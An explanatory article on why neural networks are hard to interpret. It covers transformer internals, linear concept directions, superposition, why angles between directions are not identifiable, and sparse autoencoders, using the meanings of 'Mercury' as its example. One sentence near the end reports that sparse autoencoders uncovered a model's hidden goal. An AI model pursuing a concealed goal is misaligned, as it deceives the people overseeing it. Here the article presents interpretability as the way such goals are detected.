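# The black-box problem and the limits of measuring how neural networks represent concepts

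## What the black-box problem is, and what measuring context needs would take

The black-box problem is the difficulty of explaining how a neural network gets from its input to its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. These are set not by a programmer but by a training procedure, which adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Engineers therefore decide how a network learns but not what it learns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point at the start of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings.

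The black-box problem has practical effects for people who use large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the quality of an answer depends on what the request includes and leaves out. If people could read from the network's numbers which concepts it has formed and how a given sentence affects those concepts, they could in principle work out in advance how much to tell it. Without that ability, they usually find out by trial and error.

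### The parts of a language model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which alters them. It then uses the final list at the last position to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for each further token of the answer.

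A layer's activations are the numbers the network computes there while processing a particular input. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay the same from one request to the next.

Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens so far, then adds in a mixture of their numbers in proportion to those weights. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, handles each position separately. It expands the list of numbers at that position into a longer one, applies a simple function to every entry (the original transformer replaced negative values with zero), and shrinks the result back to its former length. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the entries of the longer list.

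Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its result to the list already there, and the running total is the residual stream. For one token in a model with two layers, the total at the end is

h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the list the token starts with, a₁ and m₁ are what the attention and the MLP of layer 1 add, and a₂ and m₂ are the same for layer 2. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, most of which, as Barez and colleagues explain, folds into the neighbouring calculations.) Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask what any one component contributed to it.

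Attention matters most for questions about context, because it is the only part of a layer where one token's numbers can affect another's. The request "write a page about Mercury" could mean the planet, the metal or the Roman god, but the name enters the network as the same list of numbers in all three cases. If the activations at the name in later layers differ between a prompt about orbits and a prompt about thermometers, the difference came from the surrounding words, through attention. In the standard design, attention draws only on earlier positions, so a phrase that comes after the name ("the one the Romans worshipped") does not change the activations at the name itself. It affects only later positions, including the one from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. Anyone trying to tell from the activations which Mercury is meant therefore has to choose which positions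 to examine.

### Two meanings of "black box"

*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) credits Frank Pasquale with popularising the phrase "black box" in 2015 for systems where people can see the inputs and outputs but can't tell how one becomes the other. Two quite different situations fit that description.

Some programs are black boxes because a company keeps them secret. Outsiders see only the inputs and outputs, as users of a chatbot do. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, mention COMPAS, proprietary software that US courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend. Its documentation suggests that the calculation is simple enough to understand, so outsiders could probably follow it if the owner published it.

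A model can also be a black box when people can inspect its contents but can't understand them. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), counts a function as a black box if it is proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend, and she puts deep learning mostly in the second category. Jenna Burrell, whose 2016 analysis Doboszewski and Elder summarise, identifies three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Disclosure can address the first and education the second, but scale and complexity remain a problem even for the company's own engineers.

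Suppose a model has 50 layers and keeps 4,000 numbers per token in its residual stream. A prompt of a thousand tokens then produces 200 million activations there, counting once per layer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the parameters, can print all its activations. Anthropic, which has full access to its own Claude models, wrote in 2024 that opening the black box "doesn't necessarily help", because inside is a long list of numbers without clear meaning. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), even designers who can watch the whole learning process may not understand how the network learns.

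Philosophers had terms for this problem before modern language models existed. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every part of it that matters for knowing the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know all those parts, given their nature. He was writing about scientific simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or team to follow. He used the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", with nothing on it to identify the turbulence or the temperature.

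Physicists can use the tape to find the water's temperature. They had the concept of temperature long before they had computers, and they have a formula for calculating it from the motion of molecules. Without the formula, more tape wouldn't help. A language model's activations are much like the tape, and the dispute is over how many such formulas anyone has for them.

Ratti (2026) recounts in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Humphreys later extended his idea to deep networks under the name "representational opacity". A psychiatrist helping to build a conventional model of brain scans picks variables such as cortical thickness, so the numbers in the model have a meaning from the start. A deep network constructs its own variables. It spreads each variable over many units, and each unit takes part in many variables.

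Ratti thinks Humphreys overstated this problem. He argues that in cancer genomics, opacity stops biologists from turning a large network into an account of how a tumour works, but they can still check the network's tumour classes against clinical and laboratory measures. Doboszewski and Elder similarly argue that people can establish an instrument's reliability from its performance if they have independent checks on its results. The same objection applies to prompts, since anyone who wants to know whether a particular prompt produces an acceptable page about Mercury can read the page. Trials are a weaker guide to prompts that nobody has run, and a bad page does not by itself show what the prompt lacked. Looking inside the network might be worth the effort in those cases.

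### Latent space, concepts and features

An activation made up of 4,000 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. The latent space of a layer is the space of all activations possible at that layer, and each input corresponds to a point in it. In *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term for all of these spaces in a model together, so that a text traces a path through them before the model turns the result into probabilities over tokens. They also note that single dimensions have no straightforward human meaning. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model stores more features than there are dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. Many researchers therefore instead study directions in the space along which a feature is said to grow stronger or weaker.

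A concept is a category or property that people have a use for, such as "planet", "gender" or "is a true statement". A feature is something a network represents, whether or not it matches a human concept. A network could have a feature for planets, or one for capitalised names that appear in both astronomy and chemistry, a category people have no need to name. The distinction matters because a network that separates planets from metals might put the boundary in a different place than an astronomer would.

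Researchers use "concept" and "feature" inconsistently. Barez and colleagues use nearly the reverse convention. Their "concept" may be something humans have no way to describe, while their "feature" is a structure in the activations that goes with a concept, predicts its presence and causally affects the model's behaviour. They use the word "bank" to show that recognising a concept can require context, since only the rest of the sentence settles whether money or a river is involved. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions and parts of circuits (small subnetworks that account for a behaviour) among the things researchers call features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also point out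 that "feature" sometimes means the thing inside the network that does the representing, such as a direction, and sometimes the thing it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Asking what a model represents about Mercury is a different project from asking where and in what form it does so.

### Context and context need

Context is everything the model receives before it answers, including instructions, documents and earlier conversation. Much of it may come from sources other than the user. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes systems that search a database and attach what they find, such as a company's HR policies or style guide, and others that add information about the user, such as calendar events. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) writes this as C = A(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ), where a procedure A assembles the context C from n separate components. Older work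 on prompts had treated context as one fixed string. If someone types "write a page about Mercury" into an assistant that has just fetched a chemistry syllabus, the model receives the syllabus along with the request.

Context need is the information a prompt must supply for a given model to do a given task to a stated standard. It depends on all three, so a sentence has no context need by itself. Suppose a parent asks for a page about Mercury for an eight-year-old's homework on the solar system. If the page only had to be accurate and about something called Mercury, the bare request might well be enough. But the parent needs a page about the planet, at the right reading age, that perhaps covers the points the teacher wants. The parent would have to supply less information to a model that tends to write simply and interpret "Mercury" as the planet than to one that tends to write about chemistry.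 The related "minimal context length" in *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) is narrower. It is the number of most recent tokens a model requires to predict the next one correctly and confidently.

### What a calculation from the inside would require

To calculate context needs from a model's activations instead of testing prompts one by one, a researcher would need a list of the model's features, a scale for measuring each one, a rule for how context changes them, and an account of how they affect the output.

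A calculation can include only features that somebody has found, so its result depends on how complete the list of features is. For the homework page, the list would have to cover the different meanings of "Mercury", as well as reading level, length and whatever the model represents about schoolwork. Gaps in the list are hard to notice. If it includes the planet, the metal and the god but not the record label, the meaning of a record collector's request could look settled when it is not.

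The scale turns "the planet feature is active" into a quantity. Suppose the planet feature measures 6 and the metal feature measures 3. The planet reading may be twice as strong, or the two features may run over different ranges, in which case comparing the numbers directly is meaningless. Researchers also have to establish whether zero means that the metal is absent from the request or only that it is no more prominent than usual.

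With a rule for how context affects features, a researcher could predict the effect of extra words before running the model on them. Adding "for an astronomy lesson" should strengthen the planet feature, but the size of the increase may depend on the rest of the prompt. It might be smaller after three paragraphs on Roman religion. If every combination of phrases has to be measured separately, predicting the effect saves no work over trial and error.

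Activations can carry information that later layers never use, so the planet feature might become more active without affecting the text. Linking the feature to the output therefore requires showing that a change in the feature changes the text, and by how much. This relationship also has to hold over hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes part of the context for the next.

These pieces fit together in one line. Let c be the request as it stands and x a possible addition to it. Write f(c + x) for the values of all the features once the addition is in place, q for the function that links those values to the quality of the resulting page, and s for the standard. The context need is then the smallest x for which

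q(f(c + x)) ≥ s

Two parts of this do not come from the network. The parent sets the standard s, and would still have to decide what counts as good enough even with a complete reading of the activations. "Smallest" also needs a unit, such as words, separate facts or the units of information used in entropy calculations.

A number produced this way would measure "context need" only if it had construct validity, meaning that it captured the thing it was named after. The term comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, applied it to tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits. Tests of language models raise the same problem. GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, is used to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning", but its score counts exact matches with the right answers, so any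 claim about reasoning needs a further argument. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned something contested, and only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the test measured what it was meant to. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) repeats a recommendation from Wallach and colleagues to turn the loose everyday notion into an explicit definition before designing the test. Measurements inside a network need the same care. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activations, may instead detect something that tends to accompany the concept. For the homework page, one could count the words the parent has to add before the model writes about the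 right Mercury. The count might be two ("the planet"), which would fairly measure what it takes to settle the name but not context need, because the page could still be far too hard for an eight-year-old.

Researchers disagree about how far anyone has met the four requirements and whether they all make sense. The research orientations that Barez and colleagues distinguish include "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete account of a network's mechanisms, and "pragmatic" interpretability, which looks for internal methods that help with particular safety tasks. They also say that the field's core hypotheses about how networks represent information still lack rigorous proof. Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct list of features. They think a network may have several good decompositions, each suited to a different purpose, just as biologists study ecosystems,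 organs and cells without asking which is the true level. On that view, one list of features might be best for predicting which Mercury a page will describe and another for predicting how hard the page will be to read, with no further fact about which list is the model's own.

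## What the mathematics of concept directions does and does not fix

To list a model's features, a researcher first has to assume something about the form in which a network stores them. Most work in the field assumes the linear representation hypothesis: features correspond to directions in latent space, and the activations for an input are the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In symbols,

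f(x) = Az(x)

where f(x) is the list of activations for input x. A is a matrix, a table of numbers, with one column per feature, and each column is that feature's direction. The list z(x) gives the strengths. It is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero for any one text. Suppose a layer keeps only two numbers per token, with (1, 0) as the planet direction and (0, 1) as the metal direction. A text with planet strength 6 and metal strength 3 then has the activations 6 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (6, 3).

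The idea grew out of word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that earlier systems assigned to single words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave something close to "queen", as if one fixed step led from male words to female ones. The pattern was less consistent than this famous example suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, reportedly solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. They also found that five papers had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022, and 612 by the end of 2025.

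*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reason for expecting networks to store features as directions. Most of a network's computation is multiplying and adding, and if a feature is stored as a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in a single step. This makes this kind of storage convenient, but doesn't prove that networks use it.

### Strong, weak and causal versions

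Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that the hypothesis could mean either that all the features a network uses are directions (the strong version) or that some are (the weak version). Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because, as Lee and colleagues complain, its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the hypothesis doesn't cover that feature.

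Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a more exact version in 2024, using pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". They considered three claims: the differences within pairs all lie along one line, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding the concept's direction to the activations changes the concept in the output. The causal version takes its name from the last claim.

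At the last layer, the connection between directions and outputs is exact. Let h be the final activations and g(y) the output vector that the model keeps for token y. The model scores each token with the dot product h · g(y), which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. When one compares two tokens, the total cancels:

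log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (g(queen) − g(king))

The difference between the two output vectors is therefore a direction that measures the model's preference for "queen" over "king". If the right-hand side is 2, "queen" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "king".

To connect their three claims, Park and colleagues also needed an inner product, a rule for multiplying vectors that determines lengths and angles. They chose one that reflects which concepts can vary independently. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes two concepts as causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. For example, gender and language are causally separable because a word can be male or female in either English or French. The "causal inner product" makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

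The method needs concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as a concept with no such pair. The two meanings of "Mercury", the planet and the metal, are similarly awkward because the model writes the same word for both.

The proofs also cover only the last layer, so they don't justify a probe at, for example, layer 15 of 28. The equation above depends on h going straight into the final dot product, but activations from earlier layers pass through more attention and MLP steps first. Yibo Jiang and colleagues' proof that the standard training objective encourages linear structure has the same limit. Yet Lee and colleagues find that experiments tend to show the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and they list the reason as an open problem.

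### Superposition

If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a layer with 4,000 numbers per token could hold only 4,000 features. People write about far more things than that. A network could exceed that limit through superposition, in which features have slightly overlapping directions.

Researchers had speculated about superposition before Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022, in very small networks trained on made-up data. One network had to store five features in two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

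Because the pentagon's directions overlap, an active feature also affects the measurements of the other four. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while corners that aren't neighbours have a cosine of −0.81. Suppose one feature is active at strength 1, and the network measures each feature by taking the dot product with its direction. The active feature measures 1, its two neighbours 0.31 and the other two −0.81. If the network then subtracts 0.31 from each measurement and replaces negative results with zero, only the active feature is left, at 0.69.

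If two features that aren't neighbours are active together, each measures 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the absent feature between them measures 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the same subtraction, only the absent feature is left, so the network's output is wrong for all three. Superposition therefore helps only if such combinations are rare, which is why the network in the experiment dropped features when they were active too often.

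Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear" how much of their toy model's behavior carries over to real networks. Their experiment shows that training can produce superposition, but the pentagons formed by the feature directions may be peculiar to the toy model.

### How many features fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions a layer needs to hold m features if at most k are active at once. The answer depends on how the rest of the network recovers the features. If it can use any calculation, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, a result from 2006 work on signal processing. If it has to recover each feature with a linear probe, meaning a single dot product, about k² log m are enough. Garg and colleagues also proved that linear recovery needs at least about (k²/log k) × log(m/k) dimensions.

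These formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how the required layer size grows but not how large a real layer must be. With a million features and 20 active at once, the non-linear figure, k log(m/k), is about 220, and the linear figure, k² log m, is about 5,500. Doubling the number of features to two million adds only 5% to the linear figure. Doubling the number active at once quadruples the linear figure and slightly less than doubles the non-linear one. The number of features can therefore grow greatly with little increase in layer size, provided that each text activates few of them.

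The square comes from interference. A probe for one feature picks up a little of every other active feature, and as many as k of these errors can accumulate. To keep the total error below ε, each overlap has to be smaller than about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by an amount that shrinks with the square root of d, so making the overlaps k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. The harder part of the proof shows that no other arrangement of directions avoids this quadratic growth. Giving the probe a threshold and an activation function, as a neuron has, doesn't help much either.

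A layer could store features as directions, as f(x) = Az(x) requires, and still have too few dimensions for linear probes to read them accurately. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

Garg and colleagues also separate two vectors that researchers often treat as one. A feature's representation vector is the direction the network adds when the feature is present, and its probe vector is the direction used to measure it. For accurate measurement, each probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. The representation vectors don't have to be perpendicular to one another, and Garg and colleagues constructed an example in which they all point in almost the same direction and the probes still work. Such arrangements are impossible if every vector has a length close to 1, but the hypothesis doesn't require that.

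### Why the angles are not identifiable

At the last layer, the angles between concept directions are not identifiable, meaning that other sets of angles fit the model's behaviour equally well. Researchers therefore can't read these angles as facts about meaning, though they often do. For example, they treat planet and metal as unrelated concepts if the two directions are nearly perpendicular, and as similar if the cosine is high.

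An invertible matrix T is one whose effect another matrix, its inverse, can undo. If we multiply every final activation h by T and every output vector g(y) by the inverse transpose of T (the inverse with its rows and columns swapped), the two changes cancel in the dot product. Every score and probability therefore stays the same, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

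Let T be [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which adds a vector's second entry to its first. Its inverse transpose is [[1, 0], [−1, 1]], which subtracts the first entry from the second. T changes the activations (6, 3) to (9, 3), and the inverse transpose changes an output vector (2, 1) to (2, −1). The score is 15 both before the change (6 × 2 + 3 × 1) and after it (9 × 2 − 3 × 1).

The angle between the directions does change. The planet direction stays at (1, 0), but the metal direction moves from (0, 1) to (1, 1), so their cosine rises from 0 to 0.71. One researcher would report that the concepts are unrelated and another that they are closely related, although their models give every answer with the same probability. No experiment on the models' outputs could show which report is right.

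The transformation also changes the probes. Before it, the vector (1, 0) could both represent and measure the planet. Afterwards, the planet's probe is (1, −1), which gives 1 for the planet direction and 0 for the metal direction. It still gives 6 when applied to (9, 3). The planet's representation vector and probe vector are now 45 degrees apart, though the model's behaviour has not changed.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, worked out which common measurements survive which changes. A few of their results are:

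| Measurement | Any invertible change | Rotation and uniform rescaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions that a set of directions spans | Same | Same | Same |
| Cosine between two directions | Can change | Same | Same |
| Length of a direction, or size of a steering step | Can change | Can change | Same |

The last row matters when comparing feature strengths. In f(x) = Az(x), doubling the length of the metal direction and halving its strength leaves the activations unchanged. Whether the planet feature is "twice as strong" as the metal feature therefore depends on the lengths the researcher chooses for their directions. Researchers often set every length to 1, but this is a convention, and T would change which vectors have length 1.

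Linearity is more robust than the angles between concept directions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a 2024 theorem on models that give the same output probabilities. Under certain conditions, if one such model has a linear property of the kind the theorem covers, all of them do.

One response to the problem is Park and colleagues' causal inner product, which replaces the ordinary cosine with a rule for angles that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. Satvik Golechha and colleagues objected that perpendicular directions are poor evidence of anything in a space with thousands of dimensions, because even random directions are almost perpendicular there. They also showed that whitening, a transformation that evens out the spread of the data, can produce the same result without any conceptual structure. Yao and colleagues still see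 some value in stating which inner product is used, because the two sides can then argue about whether it is the right one.

### What limits the freedom in other layers

Inside the MLP, the activation function rules out most choices of T. For example, replacing the negative in (1, −1) with zero gives (1, 0), which the T above leaves unchanged. In the opposite order, T turns (1, −1) into (0, −1), and replacing the negative with zero gives (0, 0). Because the results differ, one can't apply T to the neurons and cancel it afterwards. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The individual neurons are special directions, so it at least makes sense to ask what one of them responds to, although features need not line up with the neurons.

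Attention allows much more freedom. To decide how much one token should draw on another, a model computes a query vector for the first and a key vector for the second, and takes their dot product. As before, applying T to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys leaves the dot product unchanged. Many models also mark the order of tokens by rotating pairs of entries, which reduces the freedom to rotating and rescaling each pair separately, but this can still change the cosines between keys.

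KeyDiff, a method for saving memory on long prompts, discards stored keys based on their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it performs well, but they point out that it could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that behave identically. They suggest measuring how much the attention score would change, on average, if one key replaced another, because that quantity is the same in both versions.

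The residual stream has no special axes, but it is more constrained than the last layer's final dot product. Before each attention or MLP step, the model divides a token's numbers by their overall size. A T that stretches some directions more than others would change some tokens' sizes more than others, and later steps couldn't cancel the effect exactly. Rotations change neither sizes nor cosines, so there is more reason to treat angles in the residual stream as properties of the model than angles between keys.

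Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one trained model are facts about that model, whatever other versions might exist. But a researcher who wants to draw a more general conclusion, for example that language models treat planets and metals as unrelated, would have to retrain the model from a different random start and show that the angles stay stable. They say that researchers rarely do this.

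### Conditions that would fix the list of features

The equation f(x) = Az(x) has a further ambiguity even when the activations are left unchanged. The point (6, 3) can be described exactly either as planet 6 and metal 3, or as 3 units of a "planet-and-metal" feature with the direction (1, 1) plus 3 units of planet.

Sparsity is a reason to prefer the original list. A text only about the metal has the activations (0, 3), which can be described with one feature from the original list. The alternative list requires two features, with 3 units of "planet-and-metal" and −3 units of planet. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Suppose every text can be described exactly using at most K features from a list of M. Then no other list can describe all the texts with fewer than K features each, and any shorter list needs at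 least 2K features for some text. Any other list of the same length and sparsity contains the same features in a different order. Peng and colleagues call the features on such a list atomic.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the equation holds exactly, that no feature strength is negative, and that the directions are distinct enough for the activations to determine the strengths. The texts must also include every combination of K features, at sufficiently varied strengths. Real texts can't include every combination, because some features imply others. For example, a text about the planet Mercury is always about a planet. Peng and colleagues have a separate result for simple hierarchies of this kind, but it recovers only when each feature is active, not its exact direction.

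They tested the theory with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as short lists of features. The theory predicts that larger autoencoders will keep the common features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. In autoencoders with 4,096 features, about 70% of the directions had a match in each of five larger versions, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, the overlap was mostly around zero and at most 15%. The theory also predicts that a broad feature that disappears as the autoencoder grows will return as it grows further, and this happened in one case with a feature for words beginning with "a".

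These are successes for a theory that could have failed, but they leave a good deal open. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. That is far closer than chance in a space of 3,000 or 4,000 dimensions, but matching directions need not be identical. Both models they tested were embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search, so we can't assume that the residual stream of a chatbot behaves the same way. The mathematical guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, an autoencoder 100 times as large is guaranteed to find only about ten times as many atomic features, although simulations did much better.

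Even a perfect result of this kind would not determine the angles between concept directions. If A and z describe the original activations, then TA and the same z describe the activations transformed by T.

### Features as log-probabilities

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from a different idea of what a feature strength is. They imagine that hidden concepts, such as topic, tense or sentiment, generate each text, and that a model learns about them by predicting the next token. They prove that under certain conditions the final activations are approximately

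f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x), …, log p(zₗ | x)] + b

where each p(zᵢ | x) covers the possible values of one concept, given the text so far, and b is a constant. The activations would then be a mixture of log-probabilities.

This would supply the scale that f(x) = Az(x) lacks. If "write a page about Mercury" makes the planet 60% likely, the metal 30% and the god 10%, the natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. The difference of 0.69 between the planet and the metal means that the planet is twice as likely. Zero would mean that a concept certainly applies, whereas in the atomic theory it means that a feature is absent. The numbers in the list are therefore different quantities under the two theories, so what a good method should find also differs.

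The proof assumes that the model has learned to predict as well as possible, and it adds three conditions. First, the differences between the output vectors must span the whole space, which is easy to satisfy with a large vocabulary. Second, the text so far must leave almost no uncertainty about the concepts. Third, knowing the next token must change the probabilities of the concepts very little. Liu and colleagues defend the third condition by arguing that a token usually bears on only a few concepts. "King" and "queen" look like an exception, since either word nearly determines the gender.

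The condition about uncertainty causes the most trouble for measuring context needs, because it excludes cases like a 60/30/10 split. If the parent adds "for an astronomy lesson" and the planet's share rises to 98%, the condition comes much closer to holding, but by then the parent has supplied most of the context needed to settle what the name refers to. The theorem is therefore weakest for underspecified prompts, which are the ones people would most want to measure.

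Even where the conditions hold, recovering the concepts requires undoing the mixing, and many different lists of concepts would produce the same activations. Liu and colleagues narrow the choice by assuming that only a few concepts have a high probability in any one text. They compared the resulting features with estimates from probes trained on 27 counterfactual pairs, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The best version of their method reached correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, it often scored higher, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The correlations suggest that the method picks out the right concepts somewhat more often, but they can't confirm the scale, because multiplying all the values by ten or adding a constant doesn't change a correlation.

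### Stating a claim precisely enough to test

Lee and colleagues argue that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question, because the theorems apply only under particular conditions. They would instead ask whether a feature is linearly represented at one place in one model, for one definition of a feature and one set of texts. A feature meets this standard if some linear probe can predict it with an average error below a stated tolerance.

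All four parts can change the answer. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, Jack Merullo and colleagues found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, which often appear together in training data, but not between companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often. Results also depend on how researchers define the concept. Probes of a network that plays the board game Othello were far more accurate when researchers labeled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. One project used "gender" to mean the difference between "king" and "queen", while another used it to mean biased assumptions about nurses, so evidence about one is of little use for understanding the other.

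Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A successful probe is evidence only that the network has formed the representation, and showing that the network uses it also requires an intervention.

A claim of this kind about information still holds after the transformation T, because one can adjust the probe to cancel T. A claim about an angle or a length does not, so Yao and colleagues want researchers to also state which transformations they regard as mere changes of description.

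For the homework page, a testable claim might be that a linear probe at layer 20 of a particular model can identify which Mercury a request refers to, with at most 5% errors, across 1,000 requests written by parents of primary-school children. If the probe passed, it would still have to pass again on requests from record collectors and on any new version of the model.

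## Attempts to list a model's concepts: sparse autoencoders and single neurons

Researchers have mostly used one of two methods to list a model's features. They either train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to search for features in the model's activations, or work out what each of the model's own neurons does. Early work studied neurons. From 2023, much of the field switched to sparse autoencoders because researchers believed neurons were too muddled to interpret. In autumn 2026, researchers began to dispute whether that belief had been right.

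### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one place in a model as a short list of features from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the standard formula. With h for the activations and z for the strengths, it is

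z = g(W(h − b₁) + b₂)

W is a matrix with one row per feature, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and g is traditionally the function that replaces negative values with zero. Each row of W works like a probe. The encoder takes the row's dot product with the activations, shifts the result by a constant, and sets it to zero if it is negative.

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from the strengths alone. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds everything up:

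ĥ = Az + b₁

The columns of A are the dictionary. Apart from the constant, this is the equation of the linear representation hypothesis, except that a training procedure now has to find A. In the original design, it looks for the encoder and dictionary that make the following total as small as possible, on average, over millions of activations:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the rebuilt activations differ more from the real ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features for every token, and the result would be no easier to read than the activations.

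In the earlier two-number layer, planet 6 and metal 3 give the activations (6, 3). With λ = 2 and the constants left out, strengths of 6 and 3 rebuild the activations perfectly, and the penalty is 2 × 9 = 18. Strengths of 5 and 2 rebuild them as (5, 2), with a reconstruction error of 1 + 1 = 2 and a penalty of 2 × 7 = 14, for a total of 16. Training therefore favours the less accurate answer. The penalty also distorts the ratio between the features, making planet two and a half times as strong as metal instead of twice as strong. Later designs reduce this distortion, for example by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and dropping the penalty on strength.

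A single "planet-and-metal" feature pointing at (6, 3) would lower the total further, to 12.4 at a strength of about 5.7. Because the loss rewards short descriptions, the autoencoder might well give this mixture its own entry if enough texts combined the two meanings in that proportion, whether or not the model treats it as one thing. Peng and colleagues' theorem on atomic features gives conditions under which the shortest description is also unique, but the training procedure doesn't check whether a real model meets them.

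Training also has to fix the length of every direction. Otherwise, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

The features in the finished dictionary have no labels. To label one, a person or a language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and proposes a description, such as "planets". Careful researchers then check whether the description predicts where the feature is active in new passages, because the strongest passages are a small sample that can make the description look more accurate than it is. A feature whose top 20 passages are all about planets may also be weakly active on moons, telescopes and horoscopes.

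### What the dictionaries found and missed

In 2023, sparse autoencoders seemed to solve a problem that had held the field up for years, which was that a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder split that model's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many with a clear theme, such as DNA sequences or legal language.

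In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's researchers trained a larger dictionary, with 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet. To check how complete it was, they looked for features representing the London boroughs. Claude could name all the boroughs when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find things that nobody had thought to look for. They have uncovered a model's hidden goal, discovered that a model was planning ahead, and found features that represent whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. The last finding is directly relevant to context need, since a user has to supply the facts a model lacks.

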